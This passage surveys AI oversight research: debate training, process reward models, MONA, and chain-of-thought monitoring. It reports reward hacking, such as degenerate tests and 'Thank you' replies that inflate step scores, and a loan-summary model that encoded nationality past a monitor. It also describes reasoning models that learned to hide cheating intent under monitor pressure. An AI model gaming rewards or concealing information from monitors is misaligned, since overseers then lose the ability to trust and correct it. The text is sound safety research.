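The rise in accuracy does not show much about whether training debaters helps, because the figures compare versions of the judge over the same range of debaters. Radhakrishnan also found no strong link between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy. The judge improved because it was trained on the correct answers, which would not be available for the questions debate is meant for. The plan was to train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on new kinds of questions, but the update did not test this.

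In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which first learned to imitate transcripts from earlier studies. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from those studies. Without that training, GPT-4-Turbo sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, though consultants were right only half the time.

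The debaters then learned by a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model:

1. The model wrote two speeches, $y_0$ and $y_1$, for the same side of the same debate.
2. The researchers played the debate to the end from each speech and recorded the judge's confidence in that side, $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$.
3. Training adjusted the model $\pi$ to bring the two sides of this relation closer together:

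$$\sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0)-r(y_1)]\big) \approx \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in RLHF, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in the judge's confidence counts, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training makes a speech more likely if it left the judge more confident than the alternative did. The reward uses only the judge's confidence, so the debaters learned without being given the correct answers.

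Training the models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). When the researchers trained a consultant to persuade the same judge, accuracy did not rise with the consultant's skill. This was the first evidence that debate training can make a judge more accurate. The gain is small, though, and comes from a small model debating short stories in two turns. Full reinforcement learning on debates followed in 2026.

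Arnesen and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer side by side. Neither consultant sees the other's case, so the only difference from debate is the lack of rebuttal. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides, and relatively little came from rebuttal. But training the consultants did not make the judge more accurate under double consultancy either.

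### Finding evidence or checking reasoning

Debate helped most when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. This suggests that more of the benefit came from showing the judge the right passage than from exposing bad reasoning. Other findings fit this explanation. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses some of the QuALITY stories, notes that most of the questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best when they saw only the debaters' quotations, less well with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Adding rounds beyond the second did not help these judges. When human judges erred after a debate, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations.

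In the human experiments, judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% compared with 3.5%). Retrieval therefore does not fully explain the difference, and the amount of evidence mattered less than who chose it. A dishonest consultant can leave out the sentence that refutes them, while an opponent has an incentive to look for it. Michael and colleagues had excluded questions that a reader could settle from one or two sentences. An opponent who finds omitted evidence would be valuable in supervising, for example, a literature review that nobody has time to check.

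It is less clear that such an opponent helps with a long argument when the judge already has every fact. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to act on it. None of the studies tested obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw.

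## 2023 to 2026: machine-made step scores and training on them

OpenAI had paid people for about 800,000 step labels. From late 2023, researchers found ways to label steps without human judges, using only problems with known final answers. This made process reward models (PRMs) much cheaper to build. Researchers also began using PRM scores as training rewards as well as to choose among finished answers, but the scores were much less reliable as rewards.

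### Labels from sampled completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. This is like judging a chess position by playing many games from it. They gave a model, the completer, a problem and a solution up to the step in question. The completer finished the solution $N$ times, and a program compared each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The step then got a soft or a hard label:

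$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of completions with } a_j = a^*}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table illustrates this with eight completions per step, using the invented question from earlier about a 64-litre tank containing 16 litres. Its last three rows are alternative second steps.

| Step | Valid? | Completions reaching 25% | Soft label | Hard label |
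|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full part is 16/64. | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Cross out both 6s, which leaves 1/4. | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Write 16/64 as 2⁴/2⁶. | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 16/64 is 1/3. | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

All four steps get a hard label of 1, even the wrong fraction, because one completion corrected the mistake by starting again. The soft labels identify the wrong fraction, but they rate crossing out the 6s above the valid use of prime factors, because the correct answer is easier to reach from 1/4.

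Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With four completions per step and a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the manual ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell when they sampled more completions, which they attributed to false positives. If a completer recovers from a mistake 5% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery is 19% in four attempts and 34% in eight. Difficult problems produce the opposite error. If the completer has a 5% chance of success from a valid step, all eight attempts fail about two times in three, and the valid step gets a 0.

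Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions, $N$, grew, but PRMs trained on soft or hard labels performed about equally well. The researchers used hard labels with eight completions because hard labels were simpler to train on. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) instead trained on the percentages themselves.

The method needs no labelers, but it takes a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions. If each had six steps, the completer would have written some 21 million endings. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, that saves computing by repeatedly halving the part of the solution it searches for the first mistake. If completions from the middle of a solution still succeed, the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution therefore needs about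 four tests instead of 16.

*AutoPSV* (2024) does not use completions. It trains a model on final answers to score partial solutions, and proves that the best such score estimates the probability of eventually getting the right answer. Where this estimate first drops sharply, it marks that step as the first mistake.

### The chance of success and the validity of a step

OpenAI's labelers had judged whether each step was correct. A completion label instead estimates how likely a particular model is to succeed when it continues from that step, so it depends on the model as well as the step. The same mistake gets a higher label if the model is good at recovering from it.

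The difference matters little for choosing among answers. When Wang and colleagues used their PRM to pick from 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, it chose a right answer for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 39.4% for a majority vote. Their PRM also beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels, although there were only a quarter as many human labels, and they were for solutions by GPT-4, which look different from the ones in this test.

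The difference is large for finding mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* lists ProcessBench scores for two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on human labels scores 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 28.9. Their scores are close on school problems (68.2 and 62.5) but far apart on olympiad problems (50.7 and 13.7).

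Machine-made labels preserve only one of the two original reasons for process supervision. They can still improve accuracy by showing where a solution went wrong. But they don't support the safety argument, which required a person to understand and approve each step, because nobody reads the steps. Every label comes from the final answer, so training on these labels is outcome supervision spread over the steps. A manipulative step would get a high score if it made a good result more likely. Proposals that use step rewards to prevent unwanted plans rely instead on an overseer's judgement of each step.

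### Adding up step scores

Wang and colleagues also used their PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it after every step. Accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM supplied the reward. But after this training, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the model's answers. Before training, choosing answers with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the PRM gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%.

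Training on step scores gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking than training on a single score. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. A model can then increase its total reward by writing more of the steps that the PRM scores highly. Ten steps that score 0.9 give twice the total reward of five, even if the extra five contribute nothing.

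Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed a method called PURE, which uses the lowest score to credit steps instead. Their PRM was trained on OpenAI's human labels, so the failures they found can't be due to completion labels. The table shows a nine-step answer from one of their training runs. Positive credit makes a step more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely.

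| Step | Content | PRM score | Sum from here on | Minimum | Softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
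| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The PRM had correctly given negative scores to the wrong steps. But training on the summed scores rewards the three thinking steps and penalises all six solving steps, so the model learns to think about the problem without solving it. Under the minimum rule, the worst step's score sets the credit for that step and every step before it, and later steps get zero credit, so no step in this answer becomes more likely.

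In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a softened version that replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then adds up the new scores as usual. Low scores get the most weight, and as $T$ approaches zero only the lowest one counts. The last column uses $T = 1$, and the largest penalty falls on step 5, the first mistake. In training they used $T = 0.1$.

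With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The minimum form raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when a program checked its final answers instead. The minimum form also reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all of the extra gain came from one 40-question contest. The three methods' averages on the other four benchmarks were within one percentage point of each other. On a general-purpose model of the same size, the combination's lead was more even across the benchmarks.

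The minimum form delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. By step 270, the PRM's scores were rising while true accuracy fell sharply, and the same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM of this kind scores each step from left to right without access to what follows, so it did not penalize these replies for failing to lead to a solution.

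### Keeping the final answer in charge

Several remedies combine step scores with a check of the final answer and try to stop the scores from overriding it. One approach, potential-based reward shaping, dates from 1999. It assigns each partial solution a number, the potential, and adds to a step's reward the change in potential that the step produces:

$$R'_t = R_t + (\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Here $R_t$ is the original reward for step $t$, $R'_t$ is the new one and $\Phi_t$ is the potential after the step. The potentials of all intermediate states cancel when the rewards are added up, so a detour that returns to the same potential earns no extra reward. If the potential at the end doesn't depend on the answer, a policy that was best under $R$ is still best under $R'$.

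In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) defined the potential as the logarithm of the estimated probability that every step so far is right. If $h(t)$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is wrong given that all earlier steps are right, the step's reward is $\log(1-h(t))$. Three steps with $h$ of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.02 receive rewards of −0.02, −0.69 and −0.02. No step's reward can be above zero, so adding extra steps to a solution cannot raise its total reward. In their experiments, training on this reward alone worked as well as training on checked answers. But without an answer check, the total reward is the log of the model's own estimate of the probability that the solution is right, and the shaping theorem does not protect against errors in that estimate.

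In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (2026), Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues keep the answer check but subtract an answer's average step reward from each of its step rewards. Step rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 1 become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero, so only the answer check affects the total. Of about 84,000 existing answers to exam questions, 3.2% were wrong but had the highest reward for their question under the uncorrected rewards. The correction reduced this to zero, as the arithmetic guarantees, but the researchers did not train a model on the corrected rewards. The corrected totals also cannot distinguish wrong answers that were nearly correct from those that were far off.

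That distinction is useful in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four of 16 answers are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward.

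*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores to rank the wrong answers within a group. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH problems to 74.9%, from 69.7% with answer checks alone. In one example, a fluent solution assumed without justification that four unknowns were equal and got the wrong maximum. Its step score was 0.736, but its bonus was only 0.093, the amount by which that score exceeded the average of 0.643 for wrong answers in its group.

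In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. They report average accuracy gains of about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a smaller one. However, they found that PRM scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, where the method relies on the PRM most.

### DeepSeek's decision to drop process reward models

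DeepSeek staff had helped develop Math-Shepherd, but the company used no PRM when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that learned reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them would take substantial computing power and complicate the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises an account of failed early attempts, which also cites the difficulty of defining a single step in general reasoning and of judging whether an intermediate step is correct.

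DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic, rewarding only right answers and correct formatting. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This showed that strong reasoning did not require step scores, without ruling out that they could help. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which a program calculated as the share of words in that language.

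DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It limited the human-preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Later successes with PRMs came from much shorter training runs, so they don't contradict DeepSeek's main reason. Cheng and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 500 steps, with 512 answers per step, and saw reward hacking at step 270. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with the same number of answers per step. Neither Cheng and colleagues' experiments nor those on the other remedies show whether a PRM would remain reliable over a run that long.

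Step rewards can be safer when a program computes them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) checked each calculation by a half-billion-parameter model against a reference solution. Rewarding matching steps raised accuracy on grade-school problems to 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for rewarding final answers. But in a sample of 45 questions, the step-rewarded model's solutions were longer, and only 22% were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the answer-rewarded model's. The method also needs a full reference solution for every problem, and it penalises valid approaches that differ from the reference.

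Results on choosing finished answers are mixed. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics selected programs about as well as PRMs trained on code. But *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs on the output of seven language models and found that the PRMs helped ordinary mathematics models but not reasoning models, which they sometimes made worse. In one widely used PRM, 80% of the internal reasoning features the researchers analysed responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematical content.

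Reasoning models also produce comments on their own progress, which standard written solutions rarely include. They try an approach, detect a mistake and go back. A PRM trained to find the first error may penalise a solution for a mistake that the model later corrected. Scoring the solution by its lowest step score, or by the product of all its step scores, makes this worse, since one abandoned attempt can give the whole solution a low score.

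### Whether outcomes are harder to learn from

Step labels might still justify their cost if they carried much more information than outcome labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie examined whether they do in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They consider a fixed set of $n$ answers of $H$ steps each, written by a reference policy. The learner receives only each answer's total reward. It fits a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match these totals as closely as possible, then uses $\hat r$ wherever an algorithm needs step rewards.

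For any new policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that $\hat r$ predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps in all situations, between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the reference policy took it. The result rests on several assumptions:

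- The outcome is the sum of true step rewards, and the total lies between 0 and 1.
- The true step-reward function is among those the learner considers.
- The reference policy generated the answers independently of one another.
- The answers cover the steps that the new policy will take, so $C$ is finite.

Under the bound, the data needed to keep the error fixed grows with the cube of $H$, the number of steps in a solution. That is 8,000 times as much data for 20 steps as for one. The bound is an upper limit, so the learner may need far less.

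Surprisingly, it is enough for the data to cover individual steps, whereas a simpler analysis would require it to cover complete sequences. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 separate choices. Each step is then only twice as common under the new policy, but the complete sequence is about a million times as common.

This advantage is harder to get in language models. Cheng and colleagues, like most researchers, define the situation at each step as the problem plus everything the model has written so far. Two different solutions then never share a final step, so covering the steps means covering complete solutions. $C$ can be enormous, and it affects learning from step labels too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder, but it does not guarantee that either method will work with a realistic amount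 of data. It also concerns only the final reward, so it does not address the safety reasons for judging steps.

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy, meaning the change in expected success that a step produces, can serve as an optimal step reward. Rewarding the expected success after the step, which soft completion labels estimate, can lead to worse policies. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 and another raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. Soft completion labels rate the harmful step higher, at 0.8 against 0.5, while rewarding the change gives the harmful step −0.1 and the helpful one 0.3.

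### Verifiers that write out their checks

The PRMs so far output a number for each step. A generative verifier first writes out its reasoning about the steps and then gives its verdict. Many of these models learned from human step labels or from the judgements of stronger models. In 2026, the researchers behind *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained one without either. In their method, called TIPS, training works as follows:

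1. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, and writes out a check.
2. It marks each step right or wrong, then predicts whether the final answer is right.
3. It earns 1 if that prediction matches the known outcome and 0 otherwise. The step marks earn nothing.

In one example, a solution gives 0 raised to a huge power as 1, citing the rule that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The verifier's output states that the rule is correct but the solution has swapped the base and the exponent. Finding this mistake helps the verifier predict the outcome, so the reward reinforces checking steps even though nobody grades the step marks.

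Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. In a test with a related model, training added 13.9 points when the verifier wrote out its checks, but only 0.7 when it gave just the labels. Training had much less effect on choosing answers. When picking among eight solutions, the trained verifier averaged 73.3% correct, compared with 72.8% before training.

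The researchers also derived a lower bound on how much the written check $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ \ge\ H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here $D$ is the true outcome and $R$ is what the model has computed before it starts writing. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is at that point, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. If the three terms are 1, 0.47 (for an error rate of 10%) and 0.1 bits, the check must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

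The bound weakens when the outcome is easy to guess or depends only loosely on the steps. In agent tasks, a model may fail because of something it didn't do, so none of its written steps is wrong. Training the same 4-billion-parameter model on such tasks raised its accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. In mathematics, one weaker model kept improving at predicting outcomes while its ability to find faulty steps peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to predict the outcome without checking the steps.

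Proofs need a different approach, because many have no final answer to check and a correct conclusion does not make the argument valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ was its score and $s$ was the experts' score. It could therefore get full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while citing errors that weren't there.

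DeepSeek closed it with a second check, called meta-verification, in which a model reads the critique and judges whether the problems it lists are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the reward terms are multiplied together, a correct score supported by invented errors earns little or no reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

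The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof-writing model. That model also had to assess its own work, and when a proof was faulty, it received a higher reward for saying so than for calling the proof correct. With extensive computation at test time, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In later rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced expert scores with repeated critiques and meta-checks. The meta-checks examine only the problems listed in a critique, so a faulty proof still receives full marks if no critique identifies its error.

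## 2025 to 2026: supervising steps for safety, and the case for leaving reasoning unrewarded

Ought argued in 2022 that judging steps would keep AI systems from reaching good results by methods nobody would approve of. The mathematics experiments did not test this. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested it and found that scoring each step is not enough. If training also credits a step with the rewards that come after it, a model can learn steps that each look acceptable but together amount to a method nobody would approve of.

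### Approval in place of later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks ahead. In situation $s_i$, at step $i$ of $T$, it favours the action

$$\arg\max_a\Big[\,r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, drops the sum and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

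$$\arg\max_a\Big[\,r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\Big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the reward for the action's immediate result. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. A model can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps the overseer recognises as useful. It gains nothing from multi-step reward hacking, which is Farquhar and colleagues' term for setting up a trick at one step that earns reward at a later one.

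One of their tasks has two steps. A model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, then writes code to solve the problem. It earns reward for the share of the tests that its code passes. Another model scores the tests for correctness, at a tenth of the weight, but ignores how much of the problem they cover. Suppose the problem is to sort a list, and the model's code would pass seven of ten varied tests. The model could instead write the same test ten times, using a list that is already in order. Code that returns its input unchanged would then pass all ten.

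| Tests written at step 1 | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the code | Credit to step 1, ordinary training | Credit to step 1, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One sorted list, ten times | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

The figures are invented and leave out a small penalty for long code. Ordinary training favours the repeated test by 0.30. Under MONA both choices get the same reward, so training gives the model no reason to abandon varied tests, even though nobody has noticed the trick. An overseer who cared about coverage could reward the varied tests more.

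### What the experiments showed

The real version of this task used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training wrote the same sorted list ten times and returned its input. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same step rewards. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They suspect this affected the training in subtle ways.

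In another task, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

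MONA reached roughly that ceiling. Ordinary training exceeded it, although its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model's summaries had conveyed the nationality in a form the monitor did not detect.

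This experiment shows that a model can learn to get information past a monitor when a later reward depends on it, but not that the penalty caused the concealment, as the result is usually read. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model still conveyed it covertly. They think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned.

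The last task was a simple simulation on a grid of 16 squares. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera is supposed to end the episode after the first box. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from DeepMind's released data. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. DeepMind also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating, so MONA can remove the behavior as well as prevent an agent from learning it.

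In a fourth environment, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions. The bidders never colluded consistently, so the environment could not show whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### Where the overseer's forecast comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, then scoring the summary by the result. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to influence the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. Math-Shepherd's completion labels also score a step by letting a model finish the task and checking the result, and Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods MONA rules out.

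The MONA paper orders ways for the overseer to evaluate actions by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task alone. This is very restrictive, so the paper predicts that it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the action will be when the AI carries on. The overseer could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market. But traders might spot the applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high reward and never mention why. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

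Because MONA relies on the overseer's forecasts, the model cannot learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to foresee. An overseer would probably have rejected the brilliant move AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. AlphaGo could learn such moves safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward has errors, a plan that the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or may exploit one of the errors, and MONA keeps the model from learning either kind.

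This does not limit a model to what its overseer can do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy which optimises MONA's objective perfectly does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could expect to earn by taking over after it. The policy chooses the best action at each step by the expert's standards, whereas an imitator would only repeat what the expert does. The theorem assumes accurate approval, which the supervisor in Byrnes's aircraft example could not give because they can't tell whether a question about bolts matters.

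MONA also doesn't prevent some reward hacking. At the second step of the programming task, a model could write code that just lists the expected outputs, which takes no preparation. A model can also still increase its reward by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want to combine MONA with scalable oversight, and advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate. They intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't follow, and for special cases where even a few undetected failures would be unacceptable. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think people can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

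Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's runs, and most settings were run only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The method also needs examples of cheating to train on, and an overseer who cannot recognise cheating would not have them.

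*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), by Biddulph, who had worked on MONA, and Carroll, took a different approach to producing strategies that people can understand. Their method improves a model's written instructions and leaves its weights unchanged, so people can read whatever the model learns. In environments with exploitable rewards, the improved instructions described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages before using the instructions made the model behave better and kept its legitimate gains.

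### Actions, written solutions and private reasoning

When OpenAI published its step labels in 2023, it said that rewarding a chain of thought people endorse had a safety benefit. In 2025, it warned against strong supervision of the chain of thought. The change makes more sense if we distinguish three kinds of "step". The mathematics models of 2023 wrote one text that served as both reasoning and answer. Newer reasoning models first think in a separate text, then write an answer, and when used as agents they also take actions.

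| What the judge assesses | Example | What a reward for it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Running a command or sending a message | Actions that the overseer expects to help |
| A written solution | A proof or a report | Work that a reader finds convincing |
| Private reasoning | Notes written before answering | Notes that look acceptable, whatever the model then does |

A proof must contain everything needed to check it, so a judge can assess it without considering how the model produced it. Private reasoning is useful mainly as evidence of what a model is doing and why. Rewarding that reasoning for looking good can change the text without changing the behaviour, in which case the developer loses the evidence.

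In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models often wrote plainly in their reasoning that they intended to cheat on a task, and that a second model reading this reasoning could flag it effectively. The researchers then used such a monitor in training. Light pressure from the monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under strong pressure, models could learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. So if a monitor used in training flags less and less cheating, the model may have stopped cheating or may only have stopped writing about it.

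In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train on the final output, and never on the method or on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They advise against combining a monitor-like reward with ordinary, far-sighted reinforcement learning unless the developer will tolerate encoded reasoning.

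### What the laboratories do

OpenAI has made the strongest public commitment to keeping reasoning readable. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call such monitoring an important part of the company's safety strategy. Monitorability means how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect what the model does.

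Even so, OpenAI accidentally graded some reasoning, which it discovered when it built a system to scan past training runs for the problem. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI drew a reassuring conclusion because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

Redwood Research, which reviewed the investigation, mostly agreed but described a case that both checks would miss. In this case, a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the graded episodes and loses reward only then. That is 15 episodes in every million, too few to move either measure, but in a very large training run it might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer put the chance of suppression of this general kind at around 3%.

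Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier one had affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's training. The reasoning of the older Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk reports do not rely heavily on readable reasoning, which may explain why the company had not prioritized preventing the errors.

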